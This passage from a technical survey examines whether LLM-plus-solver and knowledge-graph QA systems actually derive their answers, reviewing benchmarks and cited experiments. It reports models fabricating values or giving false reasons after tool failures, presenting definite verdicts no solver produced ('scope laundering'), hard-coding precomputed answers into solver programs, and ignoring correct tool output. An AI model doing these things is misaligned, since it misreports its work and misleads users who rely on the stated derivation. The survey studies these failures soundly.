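The problems where the code ran may have been easier, so the gap between 60.0% and 34.8% does not measure what the solver added. A better comparison starts with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, which got 81 problems right across the whole set. If the fallback reused those answers, which is likely because Pan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, then 54 of the 81 were on problems where the code failed. On the problems where the code ran, step-by-step reasoning therefore got 27 right and the solver got 45 right. The same calculation for FOLIO gives 114 for step-by-step reasoning and 131 for the solver. Reporting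 the two groups separately therefore gives stronger evidence for the solver than the overall score does, at least on the problems it can handle.

Fan and colleagues compare SymbolLKG's 57.85% on AR-LSAT with Logic-LM's 43.04%, the score that includes the fallback answers. They do not say how they score a problem whose code still fails after SymbolLKG's last retry.

#### Stopping, or labelling the answer

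A system can also stop when the solver fails, as in the workflow language that *SPL* (2026) describes. A solver error there ends the run with a status code and skips the model call that would have written the answer. The user gets no answer instead of a guess that could be mistaken for a derivation, and the codes show how often each stage failed.

A system that keeps its fallback should label the answers the fallback produces. Ordinary code can do this reliably, since the program that calls the solver can check whether a result came back. Leaving the label to a language model is riskier, as Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found with data lookups in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. In 14.10% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value anyway or gave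 a false reason for not having one.

The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. It was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

This experiment did not include solvers, but solver code can fail silently in the same way. A script that finishes normally but prints an empty line looks like it succeeded, and a language model asked to put the result into words may make up an answer.

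### When a language model judges the formulas

Some systems deliberately replace the solver with a language model. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) describes LoGiPT, a model trained on solvers' normally hidden reasoning steps so that it could write such steps itself. It answers without running any code, but nothing guarantees that its steps are valid.

Current models can attempt this without special training. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do on real contracts, using ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract (the premise) with a statement about it (the hypothesis). The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

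#### Relabelling the contracts

The original labels reflect how a reader would normally interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples using the solver's stricter test, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true.

In one example, the contract restricts the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the hypothesis restricts its use to the purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept the inference from the contract to the hypothesis, but it assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the strict label is neutral.

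The relabelling changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 went from neutral to entailment or contradiction, and the other two switched between those two labels. Wang and colleagues then wrote variants of some neutral hypotheses that supplied the missing assumption or removed the need for it, which brought the set to 610 examples.

Even trained annotators found the strict standard hard to apply. Two of them agreed on 81.0% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether an example was entailment or neutral, and a logician settled those cases.

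#### Five models and four methods

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of classifying the examples:

- *Simple:* the model reads the annotators' guidelines and the text, and gives a label.
- *Structured:* the model follows the longer instructions written for formal reasoning, but gives a label directly.
- *Model as solver:* the model translates the text into first-order logic, and a prompt has it classify the result as if by running a solver.
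- *Z3:* the model translates the text and writes code, and Z3 decides.

The translation prompt has the model select the relevant clauses, use the same symbol for expressions with the same meaning, and write out any unstated assumptions in the contract. If the Z3 code failed, the model had three rounds to repair it. The last column shows how much of the code remained unusable.

| Accuracy (%) | Simple | Structured | Model as solver | Z3 | Invalid code (%) |
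|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model scored higher when it judged the formulas itself than when Z3 judged them. Claude scored 83.0% with its own judgments and 74.5% with Z3's, a difference of about 52 examples.

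Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. It clearly did for Claude, which gained almost 20 points over the simple prompt, while Qwen and Llama gained 4.0 and 2.7 points. But DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with the simple prompt than with formulas. Formal structure looks more helpful when compared with the structured prompt, which lowered the accuracy of all five models. When Z3 determined the answer, only Claude scored higher than it had with the simple prompt, and DeepSeek and Llama scored below the 48% that always answering "neutral" would score.

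Invalid code explains part of Z3's poor results. Claude wrote no invalid code, so its 8.5-point gap comes entirely from cases where the model and the solver gave different answers.

#### Definite verdicts without a proof

In many of those cases, the model reported entailment or contradiction, while Z3 found that the formulas implied neither. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because the verdict looks like the output of a solver that never ran. The rate was lowest for GPT-OSS, at 15.3%, and highest for Qwen, at 52.5%, or 28.6% when invalid code is excluded. Wang and colleagues do not say what these percentages are shares of, so they are best read as a sign that the failure is common in all five models.

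In the opposite, rarer failure, Z3 correctly reached a definite verdict but the model missed it, typically by overlooking a constraint implied by a formula's structure. This happened in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4% for Claude.

The formulas also had faults. In one example, the premise requires each party to return materials on request, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The translation added axioms that are not in the premise, about permissions, return obligations and clauses that survive the end of the agreement. A prompt that asks for unstated assumptions makes such additions more likely.

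#### Another reading of the disagreement

Wang and colleagues treat the solver as faithful and attribute the models' higher accuracy to unsupported assumptions. Their results are also consistent with an incomplete formalization. Z3 may have returned "neutral" because information was missing from the formalization, in which case the model's definite answer about the contract could be correct.

Z3 cannot connect the translation PaidMember(ana) with the symbols Member and Paid in the voting rule. A language model that reads the same formulas can use the meaning of the name PaidMember to correctly answer "yes".

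Two of the paper's results support this reading. First, Claude scored higher than Z3, so it was right more often when the two disagreed, even though the labels follow strict entailment and a model gains nothing by making generous assumptions. Second, Z3's most common error with every model was to return "neutral" for a hypothesis that the annotators had judged to follow from the text. With DeepSeek's formulas, this happened in 21.5% of the examples, while the reverse error happened in 1.1%. The figures for Claude are less certain, because the listed error types add up to 12.0% but its total error rate is 25.5%. Translating the formulas into Python code for Z3 can also lose meaning.

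Both explanations probably account for some cases, but the published figures don't show how many each explains. Finding out would require checking, for each disagreement, whether the formulas were faithful to the text. The difference matters less to a user who wants to verify the answer. If the formulas do leave a question open, as Z3 reports, they do not justify a "yes", even when "yes" is correct. The model must have drawn on the original text or on the meanings of the symbol names, and neither is part of the formal derivation.

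Wang and colleagues suggest that when the solver returns "neutral", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would lead to a definite verdict, and a lawyer could then decide whether to accept them.

### Programs that repeat the model's own answer

Running a real solver does not guarantee that the answer came from it, because a language model writes the program around the solver too. An invented program for the voting example could end like this:

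```
s.add(Member(ana), Paid(ana), Member(ben))
s.check()
print("Ana may vote")
```

The program contains every formula, calls Z3 and prints a correct answer, but its last line doesn't use the solver's result. Deleting Paid(ana) would leave the answer unchanged, so the program fails the test of whether the derivation produced the answer.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that reason in writing before they answer. The models wrote 2,000 programs for scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. Although the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program, they tried out or ruled out values in their written reasoning in 85% of cases, and in 77% they reached a complete answer before writing the program.

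Most programs then computed the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163, or 9%, took something from the earlier reasoning:

| What the program took over | Programs |
|---|---|
| The whole answer, printed without computing it | 47 |
| Some decisions, written in as fixed values | 88 |
| An order or preference that leads the search to that answer | 28 |

Forty of the 47 came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, writing plain Python for one dataset, so the risk seems smaller for programs that call a solver. When the earlier reasoning was right, all 26 of the printed answers that Amonkar and colleagues could check were correct, so a benchmark that checks only outputs would not have revealed the problem. None of the 19 answers printed after wrong reasoning was correct. Programs that searched independently found the correct answer in 32% of the 84 cases where the reasoning was wrong, but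 in 37 cases they gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, perhaps because the model had misread the problem in the same way both times.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this advance solving by about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. On two scheduling datasets, Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The amount of text devoted to solving fell by 97%, and accuracy did not drop. A model that has not been given the data cannot write the answer into the program. In the voting example, it would write the program from the rule alone, and the club would supply its records of members and payments later. Running the program again with one payment removed would then show whether the answer depends on that payment. Hiding the values requires separating the facts from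 the rules, which is easy for a timetable and difficult for a contract.

In a related experiment, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model updates its answer when an entry in the intermediate structure is changed. In each task, a fixed calculation leads from the structure to the answer, such as adding up the points on a marking checklist. On three of four tasks, the share of cases where the answer matched the structure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower when it had to match both before and after the change. When the model passed the structure to a tool that did the calculation, this gap shrank to under three percentage points for most combinations of model and task.

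Part of the improvement comes from the tool adding correctly. But on a code-tracing task, some of the more capable models had apparently ignored the altered trace and worked out the result from the code itself, and the tool prevented this. The twelve models were open models without extended reasoning, so newer systems may behave differently.

### Restating the verdict

After the solver returns a correct result, the language model still has to put it into words. Huang and Deng tested this step alone. They gave small logical formulas, together with the results from the solver Z3, to five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters and asked them to report whether each formula could be satisfied. Four models reported every result correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, made 4 errors in 240 cases. However, untrusted text that reaches the model at this step can make its reports much less reliable.

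These verdicts had only two values, and the models had little reason to work out their own answer. Models that work on a problem themselves and call a tool along the way are less likely to accept its result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve maths problems with Python code. One problem involves the square of the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. This kind of error made up at least 15% of wrong answers for each of four models on each of four datasets.

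Such a model cannot simply rely on the tool's output either, because the model wrote the code and the code may be wrong. A solver's result can likewise be wrong if the formulas misrepresent the problem. But when a system presents the solver's derivation as the grounds for its answer, the answer should at least agree with that derivation.

#### Computing the answer from the verdict

For yes-or-no questions, a system does not need a language model at this step. The solver's result determines the answer, so ordinary code can select a sentence that someone wrote in advance. For "May Ben vote?", three sentences are enough:

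| Solver's finding | Sentence printed |
|---|---|
| The denial is impossible | Yes, the text implies that Ben may vote. |
| The statement is impossible | No, the text implies that Ben may not vote. |
| Both are possible | The text does not settle whether Ben may vote. |

With this table, the system can no longer turn "unknown" into "No, Ben may not vote". More generally, Huang and Deng prove that for questions with two possible answers, a program that catches every misreported result has to work out the correct answer from the verdict to compare it with the model's. The program may as well print that answer and discard what the model wrote.

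The guarantee depends on faithful formulas and a correct table. The table also has to match the test, because "sat" supports different answers to "could be true" and "must be true" questions. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, since code can test each option and print the letter of the one that passes. A request to explain a rule or summarize a contract has no such table.

Code can also write out the steps. In *Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematics, a language model extracts only the inputs from the question, such as n = 7 and k = 3. An exact routine computes the answer and records each step, and another component turns this record into prose. That component contains no language model and has no access to the question, so it cannot add a step the routine didn't take. The approach only works for problems that have such a routine.

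### Who answers SymbolLKG's multi-hop questions

For logic problems in SymbolLKG, a program written by a model calls the solver and prints the answer. For multi-hop questions, which draw on several passages, Fan and colleagues write that the selected subgraph "is appended alongside the raw context" and guides what "the answer LLM" attends to. So a language model reads the passages and the subgraph and writes the answer itself.

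The timings are consistent with this description. Fan and colleagues list a solver stage for logic problems but not for multi-hop questions, for which they list the time to build the graph and the time for the language model, which takes 6 to 11 seconds. The system could perhaps send some multi-hop questions to Z3, since the instructions for writing Z3 code include a typical one, about the nationalities of two film directors, as a worked example. But the description of the experiment doesn't indicate that it did.

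SymbolLKG gave exactly the expected answer to 64.2% of multi-hop questions on average over three datasets, compared with 55.0% for the best competing method. This may be good evidence that the graph helps a language model find the right facts, but it cannot be evidence that a solver did the reasoning. The paper describes SymbolLKG's output as a formal proof or a valid assignment, but that description does not apply to these answers.

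The model can also use facts from outside the subgraph, or ignore the graph altogether. If the graph lacked the fact that Ana has paid, the model could still read it in the passage and answer correctly, but a user who inspected the graph would find no support for the answer. To find out whether an answer depended on a particular fact, one would have to remove that fact from both the graph and the passage and run the question again.

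## Paths through existing knowledge graphs, and whether answers depend on them

Many systems answer from an existing graph, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, or Freebase, an older public graph that closed in 2016. SymbolLKG instead builds its graph from the text of each problem, so many of the graph's facts are new to the language model. A model could have learned most of Wikidata's facts in training. It may therefore be able to answer without the graph, and the path printed beside the answer may have played no part in producing it.

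### From planned paths to constrained output

Of the systems from 2023, Reasoning on Graphs plans which relations to follow before it searches the graph, while Think-on-Graph searches one step at a time. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, illustrate how a step-by-step search can miss answers. Their example question is which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. The graph lists 97 winners, and a search that keeps three of them cannot reach a director who worked only with the others. Some entries also have a code instead of a readable name, so the model has nothing to judge them by. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) says that Think-on-Graph is particularly vulnerable to missing facts, because a broken path can end the search early.

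A language model normally chooses each piece of text from its whole vocabulary. Graph-constrained reasoning, a later method, blocks every continuation that does not match a path in the graph, so the model cannot write a path that the graph does not contain.

### Existence, support and dependence

Suppose the question is in which country the Eiffel Tower stands, and the graph contains these two paths:

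```
Path 1:  Eiffel Tower → located in → Paris → country → France
Path 2:  Eiffel Tower → named after → Gustave Eiffel → citizen of → France
```

Both paths exist and end at the right answer, but only path 1 supports that answer, given the rule that a thing located in a city is in that city's country. The reasoning in path 2 would wrongly place Mount Everest in Britain, because its namesake, George Everest, was British.

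Whether the answer *depends* on path 1 is a separate question. If someone edited the graph to put Paris in Italy, a system that relied on path 1 would answer "Italy", but a model that had learned the tower's location in training might still answer "France".

| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The path exists | Look up each fact in the graph |
| The path supports the answer | Find a rule that licenses the inference |
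| The answer depends on the path | Change a fact on the path and run the system again |

Constrained output guarantees only the first property. It allows path 2 as well as path 1, just as it would allow the path from Alice through her husband to his child. It also doesn't guarantee dependence, because after the edit, a model that remembers "France" could switch to path 2 and still reach "France" without breaking the constraint. If the system lets the model write its answer freely after the path, the answer may not even match the path's last entity.

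Training a model on paths can also improve its accuracy without showing whether its answers depend on the paths it writes. In *Follow the Path*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) searched Wikidata for the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its known answer. They gave these paths to two reasoning models, kept the written reasoning that reached the right answer, and trained smaller models on it. With 16 attempts per question, their 32-billion-parameter model produced at least one right answer 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the original model did. A search that uses the known answer can also find paths that merely happen to end there. Both Eiffel Tower paths have two steps, so a search for the shortest path would keep both.

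### Scoring where an answer came from

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues evaluated step-by-step reasoning on knowledge graphs directly instead of relying on final answers alone. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with about 50 Wikidata facts each. Telling the models to follow the connections one step at a time slightly lowered their scores on questions that needed two, three or four steps. This result fits a pessimistic reading of Nguyen and colleagues' work.

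Canedo also measured the first property in the table by having the models cite the facts they used and checking whether those facts were in the prompt. On average, 85% were. When the models had to list their evidence before answering, the share of cited facts that were in the prompt rose by 2.8 points, but the answer score fell by 2.1.

#### The Knowledge Grounded Rate

Liu and colleagues instead measure which part of the system produced the answer. Their system first builds a chain of relations that leads from the question to a set of candidates. For the question about directors, this chain goes from the Oscar to its winners, then to the directors they worked with. A second chain looks up each director's nationality. The system combines the chains into a database query that returns the answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, a language model relying on memory might take the British director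 Tom Hooper for an American, a mistake the query avoids.

There are two fallbacks. If the second chain fails, the language model filters the candidates from memory. If the first one fails, the model answers the whole question from memory. The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) gives an answer 1 point if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model had to complete a partial result from the graph, and 0 if it came from memory alone. The average over all questions is the KGR. A second metric, Faithful-F1, multiplies it by the F1 score of the answers:

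```
KGR         = (fully from graph + 0.5 × partly from graph) / all questions
Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1
```

The table shows results with GPT-4.1-mini on WebQSP and CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions), a harder set built from WebQSP. Plan-on-Graph is a successor to Think-on-Graph that can revise its route.

| Results in % | F1, WebQSP | KGR, WebQSP | Faithful-F1, WebQSP | F1, CWQ | KGR, CWQ | Faithful-F1, CWQ |
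|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 46.4 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The KGR is useful because it measures grounding, which F1 alone does not. On CWQ, Think-on-Graph earns well under half of the possible credit for grounding. The model without a graph also comes within 6 points of Think-on-Graph's F1 on that set, so many of the right answers could come from the model's memory.

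But wrong answers also count as fully grounded if the query ran, as do answers reached through relations that do not fit the question. Because of the half points, a KGR of 69.1% could mean either that 69.1% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 38.2% came entirely from the graph and the rest partly from it. When Liu and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4-mini on 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, the KGR rose from 61.9% to 77.3%, while F1 rose only from 62.3% to 65.1%.

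Faithful-F1 has a worse problem, because it multiplies two averages. If a model answers 100 questions, half from the graph and half from memory, and gets 50 right, its Faithful-F1 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, whether the right answers all came from the graph or all came from memory. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

#### Why a label is not a test of dependence

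When a program runs a query and reports the result, the answer comes from the graph, and labeling it that way is accurate. But the language model chose the relations in the query, and it may have chosen them because they led to an answer it had memorized.

Because of the fallbacks, an answer can also stay the same after someone deletes the fact behind it. Without the fact that Paris is in France, the query along path 1 returns nothing, but the system may still answer "France" from the model's memory. Only the label changes, even though the original answer received a full point for grounding. A label records what happened in one run, so it doesn't show whether the answer would change with a different graph.

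### Changing the graph and keeping the question

Replacing a fact is therefore a better test than deleting it. A tester would run three versions of the same question:

1. Without the graph, to find out what the model remembers.
2. With the original graph.
3. With one fact on the path replaced, and nothing else changed.

If the answer changes from "France" to "Italy", the model followed the graph. If it stays the same, the model used its memory or found another route to the old answer. Real graphs often contain the same fact more than once, for instance by listing a country for the tower itself, so the tester has to change every fact that would legitimately lead to the old answer.

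Researchers already apply this idea to text. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) contains 99,094 examples in which a program replaced a name in a passage with another of the same type. The dataset is mainly meant to train models to follow the passage. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs real documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates. A model cannot remember facts about invented people, and both versions have the same structure and question, so a difference in performance between them cannot be due to one problem being harder.

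#### Premises that contradict memory

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Role of the premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats something known | Excessive rain causes flooding | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60–75% |
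| Contradicts something known | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | about 50% |

When a premise contradicted a stored fact, the answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored fact. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% for new information but helped little with contradictions.

Both models are now old, and the test is harder in one respect than answering from a graph. The premise replaces one step, and the model has to recall the next step itself, for example, that more desert is good for cacti. A graph would normally supply both steps. The result is a reason to run the test on graph systems, but it does not predict how well they would do.

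#### Replacing all the facts

Canedo's strongest intervention paired each question with facts from a different question. The strict prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, and the permissive prompt let them add their own knowledge. Scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
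| None | 0.035 | not tested |

The bottom row suggests that the fall from 0.579 to 0.005 may not reflect near-total dependence on the path. Without any facts, the models scored 0.035 under the strict prompt but 0.299 when simply asked to answer from knowledge. They were withholding answers they could otherwise give because the strict prompt told them to. A model that recognized a remembered answer among the right facts, and gave it because the prompt then allowed it, would produce the same pattern as one that had followed the path.

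The role of memory is clearer under the permissive prompt, where models given another question's facts scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. Canedo concludes that the remaining score comes from memory, and that models would have no such memory to use on a company's private graph.

A companion experiment kept the facts on the path and replaced all the others with irrelevant ones. The score changed by only 0.003, with no measurable effect even on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided. So the score depends on the facts on the path and hardly at all on the surrounding ones. The experiment did not test whether changing a fact on the path changes the answer accordingly.

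Canedo cites a study that comes closer to that test. Zhao and colleagues planted misleading facts in the graph, which lowered the F1 score of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%. The system evidently uses the graph for many questions, but the drop alone does not show how many of the new answers were the ones the planted facts implied.

#### Removing facts

Several groups have deleted facts and measured the effect on accuracy. In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as more of the paths supporting the answers were removed. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of deletion in systems that included Think-on-Graph and several plain language models. It kept the question and expected answer fixed and, in the main comparison, removed about 30% of the facts supplied with the question. Removing facts close to the answer reduced accuracy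 the most. Removing facts around the entity named in the question often made no difference and sometimes improved accuracy.

This is odd if the systems follow paths, because removing any step breaks a path. Without "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris", the fact that Paris is in France is not enough to establish which country the tower is in. One explanation is that the models pick a plausible answer near the end of the path and do not need its beginning. Another is that many of the facts removed around the question's entity were never on the path. Those removed facts exclude any that include the answer, so for a one-step question they cannot include the one fact needed to answer it. Separating the two explanations would require removing only the first step of paths known to be necessary.

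#### Adding a graph

*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) tested models on FactKG, a collection of claims that a graph supports or refutes, with and without access to the graph. On 300 claims, supplying the relevant part of the graph raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.67% to 84.33% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74.67% to 84.00%.

In the second result, the graph corrected 49 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, made 21 correct ones wrong, and left the other 230 unchanged. Of the 252 verdicts that were right with the graph, 203 had also been right without it. Some of those 203 may still depend on the graph, but the experiment cannot show which ones. Finding out would require altering the graph to support the opposite verdict in each case and checking whether the model's verdict changed.

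The graph may not account for all of the gain, either. The prompt with the graph also included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, while the prompt without it contained only the claim. Canedo retracted an early finding that had a similar problem. The comparison seemed to show that a graph hurts performance on questions of three or four steps, but only the version with the graph used the strict prompt.

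With the graph, GPT-4.1-mini judged 94% of the refuted claims correctly but only 70% of the supported ones. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that absence is easier to detect than presence. A model that answered "refuted" whenever it failed to find a fact would produce the same imbalance. This closed-world convention is risky when the graph has gaps.

Every answer cited facts, about six on average. In their error analysis, Upadhyay and colleagues say this confirms "genuine evidence engagement", but they concede in their limitations section that citing facts does not establish faithful grounding. They are right to concede this, because a model can reach a verdict from memory and then find facts that fit it.

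#### Interventions on the prompt

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "causality-aware" method for making a system's confidence match its accuracy. Its interventions are two extra prompts. One tells the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and the other to assume that it used the material badly. The graph stays the same throughout, so the method does not test whether answers depend on it. A model that gave the same answer from memory all three times would receive full confidence.

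The causal part of the method also does less than its name suggests. The final score is meant to reward answers whose probability stays stable across the three prompts, but the scoring prompt tells the model to give each answer one probability for all three, equal to the share of the three replies that contained it. If the model follows this instruction, the stability term has no effect and the method picks the most common reply.

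Agreement among repeated answers may still be useful as a guide to confidence, but it doesn't show where the answers came from. On one-step questions about films, with GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.067, compared with 0.134 when Ren and colleagues left out both extra prompts.

The evidence supports a limited conclusion about the fourth condition of verifiability, that the derivation produced the answer. Graph systems use their graphs, since accuracy falls when researchers remove or corrupt relevant facts. But these average results cannot establish whether a particular answer depends on the path shown with it. None of the graph experiments described here reports how often an answer changes to match when a single fact is replaced. This is easy to test when the system reads its answer from a query, and in that case the answer should match the replacement as long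 as the model chooses the same relations.

### Question sets with wrong answers

Most of these studies judge answers against the labels of public question sets, and the labels are often wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 such sets by hand. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3% of 300 CWQ examples correct, with sampling margins of error of about 10 and 6 percentage points. The average share judged correct across all 16 sets was 57%.

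Some benchmark labels are wrong or out of date. WebQSP gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Other labels list only some of the right answers. Some questions have no definite answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, because several people and fictional characters have that name. Strict scoring adds more errors, for example by rejecting "Australian dollar" when the label is "AUD".

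With GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues' system gave at least one listed answer for 85.1% of the WebQSP questions. If only 52% of the examples are sound, the system matched an example that the auditors would have rejected for at least 33% of the questions. Some of those matches are harmless because an incomplete list can still contain a right answer, but in others the system and the list may both be wrong.

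Many labels come from the same graph that the systems search, which biases comparisons between the graph and the model's memory in the graph's favor. If an old graph lists Humala as Peru's president, a system that repeats this is marked correct, while a model that names the current president is marked wrong. These outdated entries also provide a natural version of the replacement test. When the model's memory is more current than the graph, an outdated answer is a sign that the system followed the graph.

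A question set can have accurate labels and still not show whether a model's answers depend on the graph. Zhang and colleagues judged nearly 99% of the FreeBaseQA examples correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of the questions without any graph, so memory could account for nearly every right answer. Even a low score without a graph does not show whether the answer to an individual question depends on the graph, because the model may have remembered or worked out the ones it got right.

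Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen to produce better questions. A language model explores part of Wikidata and writes a question, a proposed answer and a database query. The system accepts the question only if the query returns the proposed answer. This guarantees that the answer agrees with Wikidata, but the answer may still be false if Wikidata is wrong. The resulting set has 10,787 questions, and the auditors judged 96% of a sample of 300 to be accurate.

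### A correct path through a wrong graph

In the replacement test, the edited graph puts Paris in Italy. A system that answers "Italy" is behaving correctly, since the path exists, it supports the answer, and the answer depends on it. But the answer is false because the edited fact is false. In the terms used for solvers, the derivation is valid but the argument is unsound.

Gaps in the graph are harder to notice when the answer still matches the label. One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Their system finds eight candidate teams, looks up their songs and returns Washington Huskies football, which matches the label exactly. But Robinson, who became a professional basketball player, also played basketball for the same university, whose teams share the song. With a more complete graph, the system would presumably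 have returned both teams.

Rules, like facts, can be wrong. Jwa and colleagues warn that their derivability check returns a wrong answer as derived when its knowledge about relations is wrong. For example, a rule that everything is located in its namesake's country would make the check accept path 2 as a derivation.

All such errors matter more when a model depends on the graph, because it will repeat a false fact and give a path that supports it, even where it might have answered correctly from memory. Canedo's claim that models do not signal when their facts are wrong is slightly too strong, since under the strict prompt they mostly declined to answer from another question's facts. But those facts were about something else, and a single false fact about the right entity gives a model much less reason to decline. Canedo therefore recommends controlling who can write to the graph as carefully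 as who can write to the prompt.

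## What gains in benchmark accuracy show about the reasoning

The evidence that developers usually give for these systems is accuracy, the share of final answers that match a benchmark's labels. A right answer can rest on faithful formulas or on unfaithful ones, and accuracy adds the two together. Let f be the share of problems with a faithful formalization, and suppose that the system answers all of those correctly. Let g be the share of the other problems that it also gets right. Then:

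```
accuracy = f + (1 − f) × g
```

With f = 70% and g = 50%, accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%. Of every 85 right answers, 15 (17.6%) come from unfaithful formulas. A value of 50% for g is plausible, since nearly every faulty version of the voting example gave the right answer to exactly one of the questions about Ana and Ben.

An accuracy of 85% also fits many other combinations:

| Faithful formalizations (f) | Right answers among the rest (g) | Share of right answers that rest on unfaithful formulas |
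|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 41.2% |
| 70% | 50% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy therefore sets only an upper limit on f, and a gain in accuracy doesn't show that f has risen. If f falls from 70% to 60% while g rises from 50% to 75%, accuracy goes up from 85% to 90%. This could happen if a developer switched to a language model that wrote slightly worse formulas but guessed much better when the solver failed.

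A faithful formula does not always lead to the answer that the benchmark marks as correct. Kim and colleagues found errors in eight of 203 FOLIO problems, so even a perfect translator could lose up to four points on FOLIO, and audits of knowledge-graph question sets found far more errors. A faithful formula can also be marked wrong when the problem leaves out a premise such as "Harry is a person", because a literal translation without it gives "unknown". If the benchmark marks 10% of the answers from faithful formulas as wrong, then at an accuracy of 85%, the share of formulas that are faithful, f, could be as high as 94.4% (0.85 / 0.90). A wrong label can also cause the answer from an unfaithful formula to be marked correct if the two happen to match.

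### SymbolLKG's accuracy table

Fan and colleagues compare SymbolLKG with step-by-step reasoning in words and with Logic-LM. The last column below gives SymbolLKG's lead over Logic-LM in percentage points.

| Accuracy (%) | Step by step | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 70.58 | 78.92 | 71.39 | −7.53 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.06 | 43.04 | 57.85 | +14.81 |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.25 | 87.63 | 90.81 | +3.18 |
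| ProntoQA | 98.79 | 83.20 | 100.00 | +16.80 |
| ProofWriter | 68.11 | 79.66 | 73.60 | −6.06 |
| Average | 69.56 | 74.49 | 78.73 | +4.24 |

All ten baseline scores match, to the second decimal place, those that Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023. SymbolLKG ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a later model. Because the table compares different language models as well as different designs, it cannot show how much of SymbolLKG's lead comes from the graph or the router. It also cannot show whether the solvers helped, because it has no score for Llama reasoning alone. Fan and colleagues describe the step-by-step baseline as a strong proprietary model without naming it. They also write that they used Llama for their main baselines "to ensure a fair comparison", but that cannot be true of these two columns, given the match with the GPT-4 scores.

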